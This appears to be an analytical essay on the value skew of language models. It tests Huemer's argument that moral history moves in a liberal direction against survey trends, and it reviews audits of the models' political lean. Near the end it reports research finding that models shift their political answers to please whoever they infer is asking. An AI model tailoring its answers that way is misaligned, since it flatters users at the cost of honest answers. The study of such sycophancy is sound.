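# Language-model value skew and the historical direction of moral progress

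## The argument that needs model values to match moral history

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer moral questions. Suppose a user asks one whether sexual relationships between adults of the same sex are morally acceptable, and the model answers that they are. A critic may reply that this answer is very weak evidence about morality, because the model learned mostly from text that people in rich and fairly secular countries wrote in recent decades. If its developers had used the libraries of another century or civilisation, it would have given the opposite answer just as fluently.

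The complaint is about models' answers to many questions. Researchers who compare these answers with opinion surveys generally find them closer to the views of educated, secular, progressive Westerners than to those of the general public. *Value skew* is this systematic difference between the moral and political positions a model expresses and those of the public.

One reply to the critic concedes the skew and defends it. On this view, models lean toward positions that humanity has been adopting for centuries because they are correct, so the lean is not an accident of the training data. The reply depends on moral realism, which is contested, and on a factual claim that anyone can check, that models favor the positions humanity has moved toward.

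### Models built from the text of another age

Developers build a language model in two stages, and values can enter at either one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and absorbs facts, styles and attitudes from them. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, for instance by giving it example conversations or rewarding replies that a judge prefers.

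Several groups have now built models trained on other text, as the critic imagines. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they pretrained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English text from before 1931. They drew the example exchanges for the first round of post-training from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, to avoid importing present-day ideas of how a chatbot should behave. They warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend.

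In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put twelve moral questions from old surveys to talkie and to GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model. They rewrote each question, on topics such as married women's paid work, contraception, interracial marriage and same-sex relations, as an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a verdict and a reason. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

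That strongly supports the critic, with some qualifications. The twelve items are contested, and the researchers drew the four from the US General Social Survey from a list they had ranked by how far opinion had moved, so ten in twelve overstates how much the two models would differ on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues do not break the ten down by item, so they do not report how talkie answered on same-sex relations. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, and the researchers then limited it to two choices. The models differ in size and style as well as in date. Comparing talkie with its "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained with the same architecture on recent web text, would be a cleaner test.

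The model talkie also doesn't give the opinion of the average person in 1930. On the eight items that came from Gallup, its verdicts agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll only five times, and those polls all date from after its cutoff. Literate and well-connected people wrote most of what survives from the period. There was also some modern influence, because a present-day Claude model graded talkie's replies during post-training and the filters missed a few facts about the 1930s and 1940s. If anything, this influence should have moved talkie toward present-day answers, but the gap still appeared.

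The pattern holds outside English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff of 1840 that reproduces its sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social rank. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained only on pre-1918 text. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller one continued with a stock antisemitic figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. That headline was a leading prompt, and the larger model continued a neutral news opening with a harmless birth notice. The sample therefore shows that the prejudice can be elicited, but not how often it would appear unprompted. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who built the Ranke-4B family of models at the University of Zurich, seek this effect deliberately. In *History LLMs*, they say they want models that reproduce the normative judgments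 of a period, and they hold that no prompt can remove a modern model's knowledge of what came later.

The critic is largely right about the facts, but that doesn't settle whether those facts discredit the model's values. Philosophers have long argued over the same inference about people's values.

### Debunking arguments and cultural contingency

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true and that we can know some of them. Anti-realists think either that there are no such truths or that we can't know them. *Against Coercion* (2026) reasons that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will end up agreeing about them. That prospect makes realism attractive to people thinking about AI.

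A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because whatever produced it does not track the truth. If a hypnotist planted a moral conviction in your mind on a whim, you would have no reason to trust it, even if it happened to be right. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, sorts the debunking accounts that philosophers seriously defend by whether they trace moral beliefs to emotion, culture or genes. Accounts based on emotion usually end up appealing to culture or genes too, since the debunker still has to explain where the emotions came from. All these accounts challenge our claim to know moral facts, but none could prove that there are no such facts.

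The version based on culture starts from *cultural contingency*, the fact that a person would have held a different belief if they had come from another culture. Most people now think slavery is wrong because their societies taught them so. If they had grown up in the American South two hundred years ago, most of them would have found it acceptable. Cultures disagree so widely that believing what your culture teaches looks like a poor method for reaching moral truth. People also can't defend their own culture by saying that its values are good, because they learned to judge goodness from that same culture. The critic makes the same argument against the model, with training text in place of culture.

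### Huemer's argument from moral history

Huemer answers the debunkers by appealing to history. He defends liberalism, which in his broad sense means treating all people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity, and rejecting gratuitous violence and coercion. He insists that these commitments belong together. He contrasts them with the unrelated claims of "schliberalism", an invented doctrine that says fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. In his view, liberalism's coherence makes it a plausible candidate for the truth before anyone looks at the evidence, and also makes the historical pattern harder to attribute to chance.

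He next claims that attitudes to war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage, segregation, democracy and colonial rule have moved in the liberal direction. He says this movement has gone on for millennia, accelerated over the last two centuries, and affected virtually every country. He finds it difficult to name any issue on which attitudes have gone the other way. This is a very strong claim, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether he chose the issues because they fit.

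He then argues that genes cannot explain the trend, by taking in turn the three things a defender of the genetic account could say:

- Liberal values have always helped people to reproduce. In that case it is a mystery why they spread only in the last sliver of human existence, after some two hundred thousand years in which they did not.
- Liberal values have never helped. That would explain why most past societies were illiberal, but it leaves the modern values unexplained. A realist can welcome it, since it debunks only the illiberal beliefs.
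- Liberal values began to help recently. But racial attitudes in the United States changed within decades, far too fast for natural selection, and there is no sign that racists in the 1960s started having fewer children than other people.

A subtler proposal is that human genes have not changed, but people may have an inborn tendency to become liberal once they are prosperous and safe. Huemer objects that nobody has explained why natural selection would favour this tendency, and that the aristocrats of the past were prosperous and safe but mostly oppressed everyone else. He adds that if the tendency responds to the wealth of the whole society, it could not have evolved, because until very recently nearly all humans lived in poor societies.

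Culture can change fast enough, so the remaining debunking account is that values simply drift. Huemer thinks drift would not produce the changes we see, which span many issues, fit one moral outlook, have kept their direction for centuries, and turn up in nearly all societies. Local explanations do not help much either. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to win a war, but that does not explain why every other country abolished slavery as well. Even if slavery declined because it suited farming better than industry, separate causes must have spread votes for women and discredited torture, all in the same few centuries and toward the same ideal.

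Huemer concludes that liberalism is spreading because it is correct. He argues that the injustice of slavery helps explain abolition by making it predictable, not by exerting a physical force. Human moral beliefs tend to grow more accurate over time, so people would probably come to see slavery as the serious injustice it is. People tend to abolish what they see as seriously unjust, so abolition was probable. He attributes the trend toward accuracy to reformers whose moral views are slightly more accurate than their contemporaries' and who shift public opinion. He compares ethics with astronomy and medicine, where early societies also held wildly different beliefs and later converged. He also thinks liberal beliefs are more credible because they oppose the biases we would expect genes and culture to instil, such as the conviction that one's own group matters more than others.

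This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the rival explanations are. The charge of coincidence works well against explanations that give each reform a separate cause, but much less well against a single cause that could change many attitudes at once, such as mass schooling or rising security. Such a cause doesn't require a special gene, yet Huemer considers prosperity mainly in its genetic form. He admits that he cannot anticipate every explanation and leaves it to anti-realists to find a better one.

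### Extending the argument to language models

Huemer wrote about people. A defender of model values can borrow his argument, but has to add to it. Written out, the extended argument has four premises:

1. There is a long-run liberal trend in human moral attitudes.
2. The best explanation of that trend is that liberal values are true.
3. The value skew of language models points the same way as the trend.
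4. Models came by their values through a process that inherits the trend's reliability.

If all four hold, the critic's observation is a much weaker objection. A model trained on the text of 1930 would have given different answers, but a medical student in 1330 would also have learned that disease comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that bacteria cause disease.

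The first two premises are Huemer's. The fourth concerns how a model gets its values, and it can fail even if the third holds. For example, a model might match the trend only because its developer built in an answer for commercial reasons. Huemer replies that a person can know a moral truth by trusting a culture that reached it reliably. Whether pretraining and post-training count as this kind of trust is an open question.

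The main subject here is the third premise, which has had the least scrutiny and is the one that measurement can settle. It consists of a separate claim for each issue. A model that condemns slavery is clearly with the trend, but its views on a wealth tax, eating meat or punishing offensive speech need checking one at a time, because public opinion on those subjects may have moved slowly, stood still or gone back and forth. Where the premise fails, moral history doesn't support the model's position, however sound the rest of the argument is. Huemer's realism allows for this, since he holds that only some moral beliefs, perhaps a small minority, are knowledge.

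Confusing the long-run trend with moral progress makes the third premise look easier to establish than it is. The *long-run trend* is the direction in which measured attitudes have moved over decades or centuries, and describing it does not imply approval. *Moral progress* means change toward better moral views. Anyone who treats the two as synonyms assumes premise 2 without arguing for it, and can no longer say that a popular change was a mistake.

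The other confusion is between liberalism in Huemer's sense and the programme of today's left-liberal parties. Huemer remarks that nearly every ethicist now is a liberal by his definition, and so are a great many conservative voters. His definition doesn't settle tax rates or immigration quotas. A socialist can defend redistribution by appealing to the equality of persons, while a free-market economist can oppose it by appealing to the wrongness of coercion. Evidence that the world has grown more liberal in this broad sense is therefore not by itself evidence that it has been moving toward the opinions of a progressive graduate in 2026. A model could hold broadly liberal values while much of its skew still came from those progressive opinions.

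### Three surveys that track attitudes over time

Testing premise 3 requires knowing how large numbers of people answered the same question at different dates. Much of the evidence comes from three survey programmes.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people in many countries about politics, religion, family and morality in repeated waves since the 1980s (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each (*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, 2025). The organisers keep most questions consistent between waves and reuse earlier translations, so changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in the wording. One of its best-known questions, which bears directly on the opening example, asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, on a scale from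 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable" (*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, 2026).

In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which began in 1985, research teams in several dozen countries add the same block of questions to their own national surveys each year. The topic rotates among subjects such as the role of government, social inequality, religion, and family and gender roles, and each is repeated after some years. This makes the ISSP especially useful on economic questions.

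The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, and the current data extend to 2024. The survey repeats questions over the years and records each respondent's schooling, so researchers can track the views of graduates and non-graduates separately and see whether a view that began among graduates later spread.

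Even the GSS, the oldest of the three, covers only about half a century of a trend that Huemer traces back millennia. Evidence for earlier periods has to come from laws, institutions and the written record, which mostly omit the opinions of people who could not write.

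## What surveys show about the direction of moral change

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast and in which direction opinion on 33 moral issues has moved in 94 societies. It uses questions about right and wrong that the International Social Survey Programme, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study put to nationally representative samples in at least two waves. The question on divorce has data from 93 societies, but the one on keeping money you have found has data from only 16, and there is less data from the Global South than from the North.

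### Change rates on 33 moral issues

The researchers turned every answer into a yes or a no. On the ten-point scale for whether something is justifiable, they counted 7 to 10 as yes and 1 to 4 as no, and dropped the fives and sixes. A person who softened from 1 to 4 therefore doesn't register as having changed. They then fitted a logistic regression, which for each issue amounts to the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

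where *p* is the share of people holding the opinion, *t* is time in decades, *a* is the starting level in a given society, and *b* is the change rate. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, the number of supporters for each opponent. Each society has its own starting level, but all societies share one rate per issue.

Log-odds are less intuitive than percentage points, but they allow a fairer comparison between an opinion few people hold and one nearly everyone holds. The log-odds of viewing homosexuality as justifiable rise by 0.64 per decade. Since *e* to the power 0.64 is about 1.9, the odds almost double every ten years. In a society where 20% accept homosexuality, the odds start at 20/80, or 0.25. After one decade they reach 0.47, which is 32% support. Support reaches 47% after two decades and 63% after three. Acceptance of abortion rises much more slowly, at 0.24 per decade, which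 would take an evenly split society to 56% support in ten years.

| Opinion | Change rate (log-odds per decade) | Societies with data |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | +0.64 | 92 |
| Divorce is justifiable | +0.36 | 93 |
| Keeping money one has found is justifiable | +0.34 | 16 |
| Abortion is justifiable | +0.24 | 93 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable | +0.14 | 35 |
| Killing in self-defence is justifiable | 0.00 | 16 |
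| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | −0.24 | 25 |
| Adultery is justifiable | −0.25 | 37 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.38 | 42 |

These rates use all the data. Strimling and colleagues also preregistered a stricter analysis of 25 issues, which included only societies with data on every question and excluded countries that heavily restrict the press. In that analysis, the rate for homosexuality hardly changes (+0.66), but the rate for immigrants' rights shrinks to −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to +0.05, so there may have been no decline.

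Comparing the survey programmes provides another check. The WVS and ISSP agree closely on premarital sex, with acceptance rising at 0.22 in the WVS and the view that it is wrong falling at 0.20 in the ISSP. They also agree on homosexuality, but not on abortion. The ISSP asks whether abortion is wrong in two specific cases, when the baby has a defect and when the family has a low income, and neither answer has moved much. The Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development*, which presents earlier work by Strimling's group, likewise describes opinion on abortion rights as "virtually unchanged" in large parts of the world. The table's +0.24 for abortion therefore looks less secure, since it seems to depend on the wording of the question.

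To test whether there is one global pattern or just an average of unrelated national ones, Strimling and colleagues split the societies at random into two halves, computed each issue's rate of change in each half, and correlated the two sets of rates. Across 300 such splits, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. For the 25 issues with at least three measurements, they also compared the earlier part of the record with the later part and found a correlation of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.86), so an issue that was moving quickly in one direction tended to keep doing so.

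That is good evidence against pure drift, but weaker evidence that every society is taking part in the change. A random split puts some rich Western countries and some poor non-Western ones in each group, so the two lists could still match well if only half the world's societies were changing.

### Issues that moved the other way

Huemer remarked that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. None of the nine issues he lists, from war to colonial rule, is among the 33 in the surveys. His issues mostly concern what states and armies may do to people, while the survey questions mostly concern sex, family, protest and honesty. Nobody polled the public while slavery was ending, so the surveys can't check his list, but they can be used to test his remark on issues he did not pick.

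His remark, as he stated it, does not hold for that set. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens has fallen, and equal standing is close to the core of what he means by liberalism. Acceptance of parents beating their children has grown a little in the 35 societies with data, which is hard to reconcile with a growing aversion to violence. Slightly fewer people now say that convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than letting a guilty one go (−0.06). Acceptance of public meetings against an ethnic group has risen (+0.17), but this is ambiguous because people might accept such meetings out of prejudice or out of respect for free assembly. In the stricter analysis, the rates of change in acceptance of these meetings and in support for immigrants' rights are both indistinguishable from zero.

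The surveys support a more modest version of the claim. The large and well-documented changes, on homosexuality, divorce and the roles of men and women, go in the direction Huemer would predict, and the exceptions are mostly smaller or rest on data from fewer countries. The serious exception is immigration, which Strimling and colleagues describe as a clear failure of their own theory, which predicts that opinion moves toward the positions best supported by arguments from harm, fairness and liberty.

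Other changes are neither liberal nor illiberal. Acceptance of keeping money one has found has grown faster than acceptance of most other behaviors, but few people would call that moral progress. If rising acceptance were enough to justify a position, it would justify keeping found money more strongly than it justifies abortion.

Adultery helps distinguish liberal attitudes from merely permissive ones. People have become more accepting of premarital sex, divorce and unmarried couples living together, but not of adultery, so a model that assumed attitudes always become more permissive would get this issue wrong. The WVS figure of −0.25 may overstate the decline in acceptance, since the similar ISSP question shows almost no change. Still, Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), a survey of 25 countries, found younger adults somewhat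 more likely than older ones to condemn affairs. In Canada, 85% of people under 40 did so, compared with 73% of those over 40.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used World Values Survey (WVS) and European data to make the best-known picture of value change, a scatter plot of the world's societies. They applied factor analysis, which finds a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers, to ten survey indicators. Two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation between countries.

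The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top, and measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes societies low on this axis as having a strong national identity and opposing abortion and divorce. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), it measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The same release reports that as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, and have fewer children, later generations move from the lower left toward the upper right.

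The map illustrates the case for model values well, but it compresses ten indicators into two numbers, so it can't show which way opinion has moved on a wealth tax or on eating meat. Its publishers also treat the trend as moral progress. The World Values Survey release concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression", and Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), the press release from Welzel's university, is subtitled "Positive moral development continues". The survey data support the movement on the map, but they don't show that it is positive.

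According to the release, societies are all moving in the same direction and have kept "astoundingly stable" positions relative to one another. Whether they are keeping those relative positions is a separate question.

### How societies can move together and grow apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed answers to 40 WVS questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1 and computed the average for each country. The standard deviation of those averages, which is larger when countries are further apart, grew on 27 of the 40 questions.

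Variation between countries increased slightly on average, and it increased most on the values that Welzel calls emancipative, which favor individual freedom over obedience to the group. From the first wave to the last, it rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. These are largely the same subjects on which Strimling and colleagues found the clearest global trend.

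Two societies' values can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong. Income per person was similar in the two places in 2000 and had doubled in both by 2020. On a 0-to-1 scale, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Some of this widening is arithmetic, because countries have little room to differ when almost everyone everywhere rejects something. If 5% of people in one society and 10% in another accept homosexuality, and both societies change at the global rate of 0.64 log-odds per decade, acceptance will reach 26% and 43% after thirty years. The gap grows from 5 points to 17 although neither society changed faster in log-odds. It would close again once both approached full acceptance. Jackson and Medvedev find that divergence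 slowed in the later waves, which fits this account but also fits others.

Arithmetic doesn't explain all of the divergence, because some countries didn't change or moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and latest WVS surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Across the seven questions with the most divergence, Jackson and Medvedev found that Europe, Oceania and the Americas had become steadily more emancipative while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Changes in which countries took part don't explain the result, since divergence from the 1990s to the 2000s also appears in a fixed set of 33 countries.

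Strimling and colleagues found something similar. They scored 48 societies by how much more weight people there give to harm and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. In societies with higher scores, norms had already moved further in the predicted direction by the first survey and then changed faster, which widened the gap with lower-scoring societies.

These results count against Huemer's claim that the liberal trend affects virtually every country. The claim may hold for slavery and votes for women, but it is too strong for attitudes to sexuality, divorce and obedience over the past forty years. Both research teams count countries or respondents without weighting them to represent the world's population, about three-quarters of whom live in Asia and Africa. On these issues, the phrase "where humanity has been heading" describes Western countries and Latin America much better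 than it describes most of humanity.

Moral views outside the West are changing. Pew Research Center asked about the morality of several behaviors in the same 22 countries in 2013 and 2025. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of them, most of all in Kenya, where the share calling it morally unacceptable dropped from 59% to 30%. It fell by about ten percentage points in both Indonesia and Mexico. In India, disapproval rose from 53% to 65%, largely among women. Kenyan attitudes have not shifted as much on every issue, and 80% of Kenyans still call homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 5% of Swedes and 96% of Nigerians.

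### Centuries, decades and recent years

How liberal the trend looks depends a good deal on the starting date. The evidence for change over centuries is dramatic but indirect. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* cites an estimate that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Changing attitudes to killing probably contributed, but Huemer acknowledges that many other things may have too.

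Opinion surveys cover roughly fifty years, and they support the idea of a steady trend more than other evidence does. Strimling and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 27 moral issues in the United States and Britain, which found that opinion in the two countries changed in almost identical ways over half a century.

The last few years look different, at least in the United States, where the polling company Gallup has asked each May since 2001 whether various behaviors are morally acceptable. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) gives the figures for gay or lesbian relations. If everyone who did not answer "acceptable" is counted as an opponent, the formula above gives three quite different change rates for the same question.

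| Period | Share answering "morally acceptable" | Change rate (log-odds per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2022 | 40% to 71% | +0.62 |
| 2001 to 2026 | 40% to 62% | +0.36 |
| 2022 to 2026 | 71% to 62% | −1.01 |

The rate in the top row is nearly the same as the global rate. The decline in the bottom row, if it continued, would undo two decades of change in about thirteen years. That rate probably overstates the decline, because it is measured from a record high, which in a poll is usually partly real and partly chance. Most of the drop also came in a single year, between 2022 and 2023. But support for same-sex marriage has also fallen, from 71% to 65%, and Republicans account for most of the change on both questions.

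Gambling shows the problem even more clearly. *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, Frank Newport's 2025 review of the Gallup series, reports that 63% of Americans found gambling morally acceptable in 2001, 71% in 2022 and 63% again in 2025. By May 2026 the figure had fallen to 57%, a record low. Measured from 2001, acceptance rose, stayed the same or fell, depending on whether the data end in 2022, 2025 or 2026.

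The stall extends beyond these two subjects. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, on the May 2026 poll, reports significant one-year drops on five of the 20 behaviors it tracks. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage, sex between teenagers and cloning animals also fell. These behaviors have little in common, so some of the drop may reflect a generally more disapproving mood or that year's sample, and one poll is not enough to establish a new direction. Gallup says that the permissive trend has "largely plateaued or pulled back", and that acceptance of most behaviors is still higher than it was 25 years ago.

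Some liberal changes have continued while others have stalled. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) reports that moral acceptance of executions peaked at 71% in 2006. In the same May 2026 poll it stood at 52%, which Gallup lists as a record low. Acceptance of medical testing on animals is also at a record low, down from almost two-thirds in 2001. In both cases more people have come to object to the practice on moral grounds, so a count of "acceptable" answers would register the change as a retreat from permissiveness. Grouping these issues with birth control and gambling would hide that opinion on killing and opinion on private conduct have recently moved in different directions.

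It is hard to say whether the American stall is happening elsewhere. Pew's comparison mostly shows attitudes softening, but two surveys twelve years apart can't detect a peak between them. Gallup's figure for gay relations was lower in 2016 than in 2025, so comparing only those two years would show a rise and miss the decline that began after 2022. The global change rates are based on even older data. The WVS records that Strimling and colleagues used end in 2022, and their ISSP data end between 2008 and 2016 depending on the topic, with the question on immigrants' rights last asked in 2013. New survey rounds are under way. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page lists the eighth wave as 2024 to 2026, and according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline, interviewing in the first European country began in December 2025.

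## How the values of language models differ from the public's

Researchers began measuring value skew by asking language models survey questions and comparing their answers with people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that leading models resembled educated, liberal Americans more than the American public as a whole. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) used international surveys and found the closest match with the United States and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) placed five OpenAI models near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

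Those models are several generations old. Newer tests strongly support the "progressive" part of the usual description, but there is much less recent evidence for "secular" and "educated".

### The progressive lean

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six came out left of centre on all three. The most informative questionnaire has 1,540 questions that Pew had already asked Americans. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a model's answers would have to shift to match those of Democrats, and how far to match those of Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. These percentages don't measure how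 far a model is from the average American.

In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) reports that the study surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and that nearly all of its 24 models leaned significantly left. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure, since an accurate answer can sound partisan to someone who dislikes it.

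The Washington Post tested more recent models on about 29 sensitive issues (results summarised by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*, 2026). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost every issue. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. With so few issues, a different selection might have changed these figures a good deal.

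Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be an exception. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations found that it leans left, like most models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

### Weaker evidence for "secular" and "educated"

PoliticsBench provides the closest thing to recent evidence on secularism. Khetan and Khetan had eight models act out 20 political scenarios, and other models scored the replies from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The average was 17.0 for egalitarianism but only 7.1 for attachment to tradition and 6.1 for deference to authority. Respect for tradition is not the same as religious belief, and the researchers did not score ordinary people on the same scale, so these numbers can't show a gap between models and the public. The map positions that Tao and colleagues found are also ambiguous on secularism. Protestant Europe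 and the English-speaking countries both score high on self-expression, but Protestant Europe is highly secular, while the English-speaking countries are much nearer the middle of the secularism axis.

The evidence that models resemble educated people comes mainly from a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues. But American graduates now lean Democratic, so a model that resembles Democrats will tend to resemble graduates too, even if education has nothing to do with it. A better test would compare models with graduates and non-graduates within each party.

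The label "Western" rests mostly on the early cross-country comparisons. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models in 16 languages on 14 topics and found that political neutrality shifted with the language of the prompt, but that no language had a fixed lean. One might expect each language to have its own lean if models simply absorbed the outlook of the culture that wrote its text. Grouping the languages by their results matched Samuel Huntington's map of civilisations barely better than chance. These findings would fit a single outlook that carries over between languages, but they don't show that the outlook is Western.

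### What the developers' own tests measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evaluations of political bias, and both report good and improving results. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair had requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether both requests got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

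OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

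On a scale of political bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show any sign of political bias, though it attributes this partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

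These results are compatible with a large value skew. A model that says capital punishment is wrong whenever someone asks could get a perfect score on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against it. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring stance because it penalises personal opinions, but it scores them together with other faults.

Both companies also rely on models as graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, against 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. That shows consistency, but two graders can make the same mistake. Khetan and Khetan's three judge models scored a deliberately balanced text at +15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models tested averaged between +25 and +39, so a large part of their apparent lean could come from the judges scoring balanced text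 as left-leaning.

### How the question changes the answer

Most political questionnaires make a model choose from fixed options, which it rarely has to do in normal use. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that research since the first studies has confirmed the leftward tendency but found that earlier tests exaggerated it. When GPT-5.5 declined to take a side on some old survey questions, Yakura and colleagues limited it to two choices. A critic can argue that this procedure produced the answers, but a forced answer may still reveal a disposition that influences longer replies in less visible ways.

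Free writing avoids the problem but is harder to interpret. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 propositions from the 2026 Swedish election. On 77 of the propositions, most of GPT's texts were balanced. Grok supported the propositions more often than any other model, but most of its texts were supportive on only 50 of them. Since the propositions point in different political directions, how often a model supports them measures its willingness to agree, not whether it leans left or right.

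In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights, but only 4.2% for the three closed commercial models. The most widely used models may therefore be fairly resistant to loaded wording, although the researchers also found that stating a user's ideology shifted answers toward it.

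Törnberg and Schimmel found a much larger effect when they added one sentence about who was asking. They used 500 questions that divide the parties, and for 30 of them they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
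| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the unnamed asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They infer that models' usual left-leaning scores come partly from tailoring answers to please such an asker. This is plausible, but a model disposed to give a certain answer may also predict that the asker wants it, so the prediction could be a result of the lean rather than its cause. The finding also has to be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that liberal prompts pull harder. The two are compatible if models start out left of centre, because a conservative cue then moves them toward the middle and past it, while a liberal cue moves them further from it.

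Some disagreements come from confusing a model's *own stance*, which is what it says is right, with *representation*, which is what it says a given population believes. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tests representation. It asks models how a particular country answered in a particular survey wave and places their answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models move toward a country's real answers when the prompt names the country. A model could do perfectly on both tests and still have a strong lean of its own. The conservative cue in the table may blur this distinction, since a model could treat it as a request to speak for conservatives.

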